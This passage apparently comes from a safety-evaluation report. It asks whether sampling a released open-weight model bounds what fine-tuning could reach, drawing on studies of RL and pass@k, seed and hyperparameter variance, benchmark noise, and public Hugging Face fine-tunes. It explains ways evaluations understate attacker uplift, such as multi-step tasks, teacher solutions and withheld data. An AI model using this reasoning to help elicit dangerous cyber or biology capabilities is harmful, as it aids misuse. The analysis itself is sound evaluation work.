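In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model tries each training task several times. Each try gets a weight, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes tries with positive weights more likely and tries with negative weights less likely. If every try fails, all the weights are zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards from that task then have no effect on the model. If each of G independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

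1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight tries, this is about 8% for a p of 1%, and 0.08% for a p of 0.01%.

However, the ceiling cannot be strict. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability. With unlimited samples, pass@k would then reach 100% on any task with a correct answer, so any ceiling depends on k. Training also makes many attempts. If a task with a p of 0.01% comes up 1,000 times, with eight attempts each time, there is a 55% chance of at least one success. Practice on easier tasks may also raise p on a harder task before the model has ever solved it.

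### Evidence for a ceiling

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

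In a more controlled test, Yue and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other training algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 problems. The model trained from it solved 19, all of them among those 23.

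Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved base models' performance without any training by changing the sampling method to favor whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. Single-answer accuracy nearly matched that of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on mathematics and exceeded it on a programming test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but they were not very hard for it, since a single sample succeeded 23.5% of the time.

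The same pattern appears in factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 21–30% to 34–46%. The trained models matched the base models' 16-to-32-sample results with only one or two samples, but with 256 samples the gap had narrowed substantially. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes suppressed knowledge easier to retrieve.

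The results also show why failed samples are weak evidence about any one question. Among questions that the base model got wrong in all 128 samples, the trained model's most likely answer was correct for 6% to 13%. Zero successes in 128 samples are compatible with a per-sample success rate p as high as 2.3%, so the base model could probably produce some of these answers, though rarely. Training only on questions with no success in 128 samples still produced 83% of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and the rewards reinforced them. The base model's average pass@128 over the benchmark was still higher than the trained model's one-sample accuracy, but a developer worried about one dangerous task cannot rely on that average.

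### Longer training and longer tasks

The developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, claimed in 2025 that it expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, who included four of ProRL's developers, tested it on 3,404 problems, with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem. The second version of the trained model solved 48 problems that the base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the earlier version succeeded on 96% of single samples, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier version still led the base model at the largest number of samples tested.

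The 48 new successes matter more for a safety test than the net loss that Wu and colleagues emphasize. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model still has the original, and can use whichever version works better on a given task.

The case for treating repeated sampling as a ceiling on what fine-tuning could reach looks weaker when a task takes many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the base model completes each one with a probability of 80%. The chance of completing all 50 is about one in 70,000, so 10,000 samples would probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the whole task 36% of the time. Training only had to make the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but sampling whole tasks from the base model would probably not have shown that this success rate was within reach.

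*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind on four interactive benchmarks. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as k grew. The base model gave most of the trained model's individual actions a reasonable probability, but the trained model's complete successful runs were far less likely under the base model than under the trained one. That comparison covers the exact text of each run, so it doesn't measure the base model's chance of succeeding another way. The gains came largely from recovering after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues restarted both models on programming tasks just after an error, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%. The trained model's advantage shrank under a tight limit on turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

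In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and drew 64 samples per question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model gained five questions and lost one. They attribute the expansion to this dependence, but the counts were the same on 100 questions where the two searches were independent. Across both sets, the ten gains and two losses are more lopsided than chance would usually produce, but the effect is small.

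### Training on outside solutions

The argument for a ceiling depends on the model learning only from its own outputs. But supervised fine-tuning can use solutions from people or from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Wu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to one base model, using the same large mathematics dataset. At k = 256 on Minerva, the base model solved 63% of the problems, the supervised version 67% and the reinforcement-learning version 55%.

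Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. They drew 256 samples per training problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

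The next table shows the results of Wu, Zhai, Cai and their colleagues. The figures for Zhai and colleagues cover both kinds of search question.

| Training | Samples per problem | Problems the base model missed | Of these, solved after training | Base model's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged reinforcement learning (Wu) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 841 | 48 (6%) | 175 |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Zhai) | 64 | 41 | 10 (24%) | 2 |
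| Supervised fine-tuning with search (Zhai) | 64 | 41 | 8 (20%) | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics (Wu) | 256 | 291 | 101 (35%) | 50 |
| Teacher solutions and reinforcement learning (Cai) | 256 | 538 | 226 (42%) | 38 |

Some of these changes are due to luck, because a second batch of samples from the same model would solve some problems that the first missed. If the failure rate follows a power law with b = 0.35, doubling the number of samples solves about 22% of the problems the first batch missed. The second batch would also miss about as many problems that the first had solved. The last two rows show more gains than that, and clearly more gains than losses. Both involve supervised fine-tuning, but the third row shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always help.

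Another weakness of Cai and colleagues' result is that their base models scored surprisingly low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 17% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 samples, while Wu and colleagues measured 83% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The sampling settings may have held the base models back, for example by cutting off long answers. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to answer within those settings. Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can exceed the ceiling, because the teacher supplied solutions.

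New data can also add facts. Suppose an unpublished manual contains a machine's ten-digit access code. A model that has never seen the manual would need billions of guesses to find the code, but after fine-tuning on the manual it could give the code every time. For the same reason, sampling from gpt-oss as released could not show what it would learn from the biology documents that OpenAI filtered out of its training data.

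### Guessing and cost

At large k, pass@k can be high even if the model has no relevant skill. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Grading errors can also raise pass@k. If a grader accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a model that can't do a task still has a 64% chance of passing it at k = 1,024.

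Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by removing 12 AIME problems that looked easy to guess, and the curves still followed the same pattern. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The curves also crossed in their programming results, where guessing is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain their main finding, but it could easily distort a safety test that uses multiple-choice questions.

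For long tasks, repeated sampling may not take much less compute than training. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 problems, with ten passes and eight tries per problem, for 16,000 runs in total. Measuring pass@64 on 300 test problems took 19,200 runs at each limit on the number of searches. Training has to process each run further, but sampling saved much less compute than it would on short questions. Drawing 10,000 samples of a one-hour task takes 10,000 hours of running time.

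### When pass@k is a useful guide

The base model's pass@k is a reasonable but loose upper estimate of the average one-sample score after reinforcement learning when the tasks are short, the answers are hard to guess and the training adds no outside solutions. In the controlled test by Yue and colleagues, the best one-sample score was 28%, while the base model's pass@256 was 69%. The value of k should be at least the number of tries training would make on each task, since training can find successes that a smaller test would miss.

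If an actor can check answers automatically and make k attempts, pass@k indicates the least they could achieve, because they can reach it without any fine-tuning. An actor who cannot check answers may do much worse, as Brown and colleagues found on mathematics problems.

Pass@k doesn't show what fine-tuning could reach when guessing or grading errors inflate it. A low pass@k also sets no upper limit when actors can train on new data or a stronger model's solutions, or when the task has many steps. A developer should expect these conditions when a well-resourced attacker is trying to break into a network or learn specialist biology. Genuine successes at large k are therefore a warning that fine-tuning could make them common, but failures at large k don't rule out a dangerous fine-tuned model. Sampling from one released model also doesn't measure how much separate fine-tuning attempts would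 differ, which the developer needs to know to forecast the best of them.

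## How much do results vary between runs of the same fine-tuning method?

Fine-tuning a model several times with the same data and training method gives different results. The runs may use different hyperparameters, and even if they don't, each depends on a random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. If the distribution of results has a short upper tail, hundreds more runs of the same method will improve little on the best of the first few.

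### The noisy quadratic distribution

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive the shape of this tail for random search. They assume that the average score falls smoothly around the best combination of settings. Near those settings the drop is approximately quadratic, so doubling the distance from them makes the drop about four times as large.

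Suppose that only one setting matters. To score within δ points of the ceiling, a run must land within a distance proportional to √δ of the best value. Random search spreads its draws almost evenly over such a small interval, so the chance of landing there is also proportional to √δ. If two settings matter, the good region is an ellipse. Both its axes are proportional to √δ, so its area is proportional to δ. With γ settings the region is an ellipsoid in γ dimensions, whose volume is proportional to (√δ)^γ, or δ^(γ/2). This gives

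P(score > y) = ( (c − y)/w )^(γ/2), for y between c − w and c

where c is the ceiling and w is the width of the range of scores that the formula covers.

Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. It counts the independent directions in which a change of settings affects the score near the peak. Settings that do not affect the score there are not counted, so γ can be much smaller than the number of settings the developer varies.

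The noisy quadratic distribution accounts for the effect of the random seed by adding normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its four parameters are c, w, γ and s.

Without noise, this is a bounded tail with shape parameter ξ = −2/γ. The gap between the ceiling and the best of m runs therefore shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/γ). A follow-up paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact expected gap, which is 2w/((m + 1)(m + 2)) for γ = 1 and w/(m + 1) for γ = 2. The table uses the paper's general formula with w = 20 points.

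| Effective hyperparameters (γ) | ξ | Expected gap after 5 runs | After 200 runs | Runs needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.95 points | 0.001 points | 1.4 times as many |
| 2 | −1 | 3.3 points | 0.1 points | twice as many |
| 4 | −0.5 | 7.4 points | 1.3 points | four times as many |

With noise there is no strict ceiling, because a run with the best settings can also have a lucky seed. The follow-up paper calls this case "heavy tail", but a normal distribution's tail is light in the usual sense, with ξ = 0. The best score keeps rising with more runs, but very slowly. If the ceiling without noise is 80, γ is 2, w is 20 points and s is half a point, the median best score is 77.4 for five runs, 80.4 for 200 and 81.2 for 10,000.

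### Testing the formula on 1,024 runs

Lourie, He and Cho tested the formula with 1,024 runs in each of three settings. They trained a small Llama language model from scratch, trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a language model, on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They drew the hyperparameters for each run at random from broad ranges.

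The formula fitted the top 57% of scores for DeBERTaV3, 44% for Llama and 34% for ResNet18. Within those regions it followed the observed distribution closely and stayed inside the 95% confidence bands. Some of that agreement comes from the researchers choosing where each region began by looking for a good visual fit. The formula is still useful, because each region covers at least a third of all runs and even a short search will usually reach it.

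The DeBERTaV3 runs varied five settings: the learning rate, the warm-up length, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The estimate of γ was still 1, as it was for the older DeBERTa model. Three image classifiers with seven varied settings all had a γ of 2. When γ is 1, going from five to 200 runs inside the fitted region cuts the expected gap to the ceiling nearly a thousandfold, before allowing for noise.

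Lourie and colleagues checked the assumption about noise by retraining ResNet18 with eight sets of hyperparameters, from poor to excellent, 128 times each. For all but the worst set, the scores closely followed a normal distribution. The standard deviation was larger for the poor sets but levelled off at about 0.12 percentage points for the better ones. They did not repeat this check for the fine-tuned language model.

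They also tried to forecast longer searches from 48 runs drawn at random from the 1,024. An estimate that assumed no particular distribution gave useful confidence bands for the best result from up to about eight runs. The bands from the noisy quadratic were much narrower and extended beyond 48 runs. However, its central forecasts were mostly smoothed versions of the first method's estimates, and when the 48 runs were unrepresentative, both methods were wrong in the same direction. The test used only one set of 48 runs per setting, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts would fail.

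### Smaller and larger models

In the 2026 follow-up, Lourie and colleagues examined how the tail changes with model size. They trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters from scratch, using 64 to 934 random sets of hyperparameters at each size. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, in bits per character.

Good settings became more common as models grew. For the smallest models, 7.9% of runs came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million parameters. A developer who makes five random runs would have a 34% chance of getting at least one run that close with the smallest model and an 81% chance with the larger one. This improvement depended on increasing model size and training data together.

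The estimated γ also fell as model size increased, reaching 1 in the larger models. The researchers did not allow estimates below 1, so the true value could be lower. If the trend continues, five runs may come closer to the method's maximum score on a large model than on a small one. However, Lourie and colleagues could not consistently predict from small models how the scores of larger ones would depend on hyperparameters.

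Some designs remained difficult to tune. In most current language models, a step that rescales the signal comes before each main block of computation. When the researchers moved this step to after the block, as in older models, many runs formed a second cluster around a mediocre loss, which persisted as the models grew. A developer who saw only a few runs from that cluster could think the method had reached its limit.

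The follow-up kept all random seeds fixed, so it doesn't measure how much seeds matter. It also covers training from scratch, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

### Changing only the random seed

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early study of random seeds in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times on four text-classification tasks, varying only the order of the training data and the starting values of the final layer.

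On RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%. Earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On all four tasks, the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs. The standard deviation between runs was 6 to 10 points on the three tasks with little training data and 0.3 points on the fourth, which had 67,000 training examples.

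On the three small tasks, some BERT-large runs failed during training and did little better than always giving the most common answer. Such failures increase the standard deviation without lengthening the upper tail, so the spread among successful runs matters more for forecasting the best of many runs.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier with 10,000 random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best seed was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so these results show no sign of a heavy upper tail. Picard also fine-tuned three larger image models with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed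 by about half a point.

In more recent results for language models, the spread between runs also varies greatly by task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Their formula for what they call variance gives the standard deviation, which was 0.07 points on a task of recognizing duplicate questions and 18 points on one version of RTE, where the mean accuracy was 69.6%. Two failed runs at about 47% and three successful ones at about 85% would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation as that version of RTE. Five seeds are too few to say much about the upper tail of the distribution.

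Zhou and colleagues also compared the answers of models trained with different seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points, but two models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so one may beat another on a particular test just because of the questions chosen.

### Lucky seeds on fresh test data

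In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether seeds that do well on one set of questions also do well on another. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After full training, the best quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the single best run did no better than average there.

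Accuracy on the full test set averaged 94.42%, and some seeds passed 95%. Jordan found that a model's mistakes on different images were almost independent after accounting for each image's difficulty. Fully independent mistakes would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points on the test set, and the observed value was 0.149. From this small excess, he estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would vary by only 0.033 points between runs.

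This comparison also shows how much of a high-scoring run's lead over the average should remain on fresh questions. If real differences between runs and measurement noise both follow normal distributions, the expected share is the real variance divided by the observed variance. The next table calculates this share from Jordan's estimates, including those from 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

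| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation | Share of a lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Jordan therefore concludes that when training is stable and runs to completion, seeds that score well on one test set do not keep their advantage on new test data. The exceptions are unfinished training and unstable fine-tuning, as with BERT-large. Failed runs may account for much of the real variance in BERT-large's results, in which case 86% overstates how much of the lead among the top runs is real.

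Jordan estimated that the real accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 0.034 points between seeds, while Lourie, He and Cho measured a total standard deviation of 0.12 points for the same kind of model. If Jordan's estimate holds for their runs, over 90% of the noise variance in the noisy quadratic comes from the test, and most of the slow rise above the ceiling would disappear on fresh questions.

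### How measurement noise inflates the best score

Suppose 400 fine-tuned models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers its own random set of 500 questions. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The best of 400 normal draws is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model will score about 85%. On fresh questions, it will score 80% on average.

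If all 400 models answer the same 500 questions, the inflation is usually smaller, because they tend to find the same questions hard. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived an approximate formula for the variance between equally good models:

variance of scores ≈ average error rate / (2 × number of questions)

The formula holds for models that are well calibrated as a group. For example, if 70% of the models answer yes to each of a set of questions, yes must be correct for about 70% of those questions. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-way versions of CIFAR-10, and it predicted the variation very accurately. For an error rate of 20% on 500 questions, it gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the best of 400 models would score about 4 points too high.

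By the same formula, some of the early gains from trying many seeds may be due to chance. Dodge and colleagues chose their best RTE run using 277 validation questions. With an error rate of 30%, the scores of 625 equally good models would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points on that set, and the best would be about 7 points above the average, which is as large as the reported improvement. Some of the gain may be real, since BERT-large runs can differ in ability, but the validation score alone is not enough to determine how much.

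Measurement noise can make a safety test exaggerate the danger in two ways. If a developer estimates the spread between runs from their scores without subtracting the noise, its forecast for the best of many attempts will be too high. And if outsiders publish only their highest scores on a small benchmark, the best published result will overstate how much fine-tuning has achieved. These errors could also lead a developer to dismiss a real improvement as luck. To check whether an improvement is real, the developer can retest the best model on questions that weren't used to choose it.

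### Why a dangerous capability may be different

These studies suggest that more runs of one stable method soon bring little real improvement. Scores from hyperparameter search approach a ceiling, and most of the extra gain from lucky seeds is specific to the test set. But the largest models studied had a few hundred million parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has hundreds of times as many. The tasks were mostly ordinary classification or text prediction, and none of the studies used reinforcement learning, which was OpenAI's main method in its tests of gpt-oss.

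Safety tests also often use tasks that differ from the training data, and Jordan found that such a mismatch increases the real differences between seeds. For models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Even so, the best of 200 seeds would be only about 0.7 points better than average on the sketches. The effect could be larger for difficult tasks with many steps, where small gains at each step multiply.

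A search can also miss a better group of settings. If the best settings occupy 1% of the search range, 48 random runs have a 62% chance of missing them. The noisy quadratic might then fit the scores well but still give a ceiling that is too low.

Even a correct ceiling, like the rule of 59, applies only to the range of recipes that the developer searched. Adding specialist documents or switching from imitation to reinforcement learning creates a new distribution of results with its own ceiling.

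## What changes when separate actors make the attempts?

The runs in the previous section came from one team repeating or varying one method. After a model's release, people choose their own data, methods and budgets, and they may be more or less skilled than the developer. These differences can make it much more likely that someone succeeds. But people also copy each other, so a thousand attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

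### Shared and private uncertainty

Suppose each attempt reaches the capability threshold with probability p, and the developer is unsure of p. The chance that all m attempts fail depends on whether all actors have the same p or each has a different one.

If each actor makes one attempt and draws its own p independently from some distribution, a given actor fails with probability 1 − E[p], where E[p] is the average of that distribution. These probabilities multiply:

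P(all m fail) = (1 − E[p])^m

This falls exponentially as m grows. If p is instead one unknown number that applies to everyone, the developer has to average over its possible values after raising to the power m:

P(all m fail) = E[(1 − p)^m]

This is the formula for the average failure rate over tasks of unequal difficulty, and it can follow a power law for the same reason. It always gives at least as high a chance of total failure as the first formula.

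The difference can be very large. The table assumes that p follows the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution from the section on repeated sampling, which has a mean of 1/3, and that each actor's p stays the same across attempts.

| Who makes the 100 attempts | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|
| 100 actors, each with its own p | 2.5 × 10^(−18) |
| 10 actors, each with its own p and ten attempts | 2 in a million |
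| One actor, or 100 actors who share one p | 8.8% |

In an example closer to a safety test, the average p is 1%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is so near a dangerous capability that one attempt in ten would succeed, and a 90% chance that no attempt can. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is then 10%, and 2,000 attempts would barely raise it. Suppose instead that a tenth of all actors have data good enough for a one-in-ten chance of success, and the rest have no chance. If 200 actors each make one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 87%.

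Real uncertainty is a mixture of the two. Every actor starts from the same released model, so the model's distance from the capability is the same for all of them, but their data, skill and money differ. When each actor makes one attempt, only the average success rate across the population matters. The developer doesn't know that average, and this uncertainty is shared across actors, so it should use the second formula with that average in place of p. The exponential formula is safe only if the developer knows the average.

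How much the developer can learn from its own failures also depends on whether all actors share the same success probability p. If they do, and p has a Beta(0.5, 1) prior, five failed attempts by the developer raise the chance that 200 outside attempts all fail from 6% to 17%. If each actor's p is drawn separately from a known distribution, the developer learns nothing about anyone else from those failures. For example, a developer without a crucial dataset could fail a thousand times and still not learn what someone with the dataset could do.

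### Variation within and between recipes

The same distinction applies to scores, which have two sources of variance. Repeating a recipe gives different scores because the random seed changes, and different recipes have different average scores. If the two effects are independent, their variances add.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within a recipe and 4 points between recipes, the total variance is 1 + 16 = 17, so single attempts have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If both effects are normal and 1,000 actors choose their recipes independently, the best attempt will be about 13 points above the average actor. A developer who ran one recipe 1,000 times would see only the 1-point spread and expect the best attempt to be about 3 points above average, and more runs of that recipe would make this forecast more precise without correcting it.

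The next table shows how the expected best of 1,000 attempts depends on the number of different recipes.

| Different recipes | Attempts with each | Expected best, in points above the average actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.4 |

Twenty recipes already give most of the gain. This is a reason for a developer with a fixed number of runs to try different recipes rather than repeat one, at least when recipes differ as much as these do.

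So far the developer has been a typical actor, but a frontier laboratory probably isn't. A head start in skill makes the developer's best result harder to beat, but it helps less as the number of outside attempts grows. Suppose the developer's recipe starts 8 points above the average actor's, or two standard deviations of the variation between recipes. The best of its five runs will then be about 9.2 points above the average actor, and about one outside attempt in 76 will beat it. With 20 outside attempts, the chance that at least one beats it is about 24%, compared with 80% under the formula m/(m + n), which assumes exchangeable attempts. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 90%, compared with 97.6% under the formula. With 1,000, the best outsider will lead by about 4 points on average.

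Some outsiders are skilled too. If five outside teams also start 8 points above average, and their results vary as much as everyone else's, the best of the five will be about 12.8 points above the average actor. Matching that result would take the best of roughly 620 ordinary actors. An estimate of how many well-resourced teams will work on a model may therefore be more useful than a good forecast of how many times it will be fine-tuned.

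### Copying, building on others' work, and unequal budgets

Separate actors often choose similar recipes. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams had 24 hours to fine-tune an open model on a single graphics processor. The winners of both tracks experimented with mixtures of public datasets such as LIMA, Open-Platypus, Dolly and OASST1. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team built its data around Open-Platypus because leaders of a public ranking often used it. The team added LIMA, Dolly and a version of the OpenAssistant data, and took its learning rate from the Platypus recipe too. Although the team tried eight data mixtures and used a much larger base model than most others, its recipe was far from an independent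 draw.

Copying a recipe requires knowing what went into it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Less disclosure should make recipes more diverse, but developers can still start with someone else's finished model. Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing layer of developers who adapt base models and pass them on.

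When actors build on each other's models, the best result can exceed what the same number of independent attempts would produce, and extreme-value theory for independent draws doesn't describe the process. Suppose 200 people each make a small change to a model, and the changes in score have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Everyone then moves to the best resulting model and does the same again. Each round adds about 2.7 points, so five rounds add nearly 14, while 1,000 independent attempts from the original model would add about 3. The gains would shrink near a ceiling, and any part of a lead that comes from luck on the test doesn't carry over.

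Actors can also combine models. The team that placed second in one track of the contest used several specialized models and a simple text-matching rule to send each task to the right one. A group of models like this can do better on a varied set of tasks than any single fine-tuned model in it.

Actors' budgets differ by far more than their skill usually does. Most of the top contest entries trained for 15 to 20 hours, which Saroufim and colleagues estimate cost about $7 or $20 in rented computing, depending on the track. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed an adversary who could spend at least 50,000 times as much.

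Unequal budgets can change the shape of the tail in a way that a few runs at one budget would not reveal. Suppose each tenfold increase in budget adds 5 points, and one actor in ten has at least ten times the minimum budget, one in 100 has at least 100 times, and so on. Then one actor in ten gains at least 5 points, one in 100 gains at least 10, and one in 1,000 gains at least 15. This is an exponential tail, so every tenfold increase in the number of actors adds 5 points to the best result, whereas under a normal distribution the additions would shrink.

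### Two thousand public fine-tunes

The largest set of results from separate actors is in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* by Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026). They tested over 2,000 models that people had derived from four open models and posted on Hugging Face. The test had 2,500 questions, split evenly between school mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

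In the best-known result, the best popular version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 83.2% of the mathematics problems, and the best derivative solved 96.0% at the same running cost. With 500 questions per subject, a gain of 12.8 points is far too large to be luck. The smallest gains in the study, of about one point, could easily come from picking the highest of several hundred noisy scores.

The table shows the results for all five subjects together. The average is from 100 random picks from each family.

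| Model family | Models tested | Average score | Best popular version | Models ranked above it | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | about 56 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 29 | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 61 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 40 | 74.7% |

In three of the four families, the best of several hundred models beat the popular version by less than 4 points overall. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, the gain was 14 points. Its popular version was weak at mathematics, and the best derivative raised that score from 40.6% to 80.7%. How much a crowd can improve a model seems to depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original developer left. A gain in one subject can also be much larger than the overall gain, as it was for Llama, and someone who wants a dangerous capability only needs the model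 to improve in that capability.

Most derivatives are much worse than the original. Kahana and colleagues report that in every family and subject, the vast majority scored more than 10% below the best model, and they describe most uploads as low-quality or broken. Like the failed BERT-large runs, these models widen the spread of scores without lengthening the upper tail. An evaluator who fitted a normal curve to all 617 Llama scores could therefore badly overestimate the best score in a larger group.

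The winning mathematics model was an official fine-tune by Nvidia, a chip company with far more data, computing power and expertise than most people who upload models. This is only one case, but it fits the earlier calculation in which a few strong teams matter as much as hundreds of ordinary actors.

Many of the best models had few downloads, and 19 of the 24 top results came from models with no performance documentation. Kahana and colleagues therefore looked for a way to find the best models with less testing. Their method, adapted from an algorithm called sequential halving, first gives every model the same 30 questions and keeps the best 100. It then repeatedly drops the weaker models and gives the remaining ones more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, a fiftieth of the full test, its pick ranked, on average, between second and fourth in each family. Even with ten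 questions per model, its picks beat the popular versions.

This matters for the assumption that one success is enough. A very capable fine-tune that nobody knows about is less dangerous than a famous one, but finding one in the Llama family takes only about 31,000 short questions. A developer could use the same search to find out what people have achieved with its earlier models. The search would cost much more for tasks that take hours to run or need an expert to grade.

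### How well public scores predict hidden ones

In the NeurIPS contest, models' scores on the open tests barely predicted their scores on the hidden ones. The contest's 182 registered teams made 225 submissions in two hardware tracks. The organizers published the open tests at the start and revealed the hidden tests only after the deadline. Among the models that took both, the correlation between open and hidden scores was −0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other. The winning entries did not have the highest scores on the open tests, and some models that did well on them performed at about chance on some hidden tasks.

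Saroufim and colleagues suggest that teams had tuned their models too closely to the open tests, or that the two sets of tests measured different skills. There is also a statistical reason to expect weak correlations: only the ten teams with the highest open scores in each track went on to the hidden tests, and comparing only high scorers weakens a correlation. With ten entries, a measured correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The contest therefore shows that open scores were a poor guide to which of the leading entries was best, but it doesn't prove that they are useless across all submissions.

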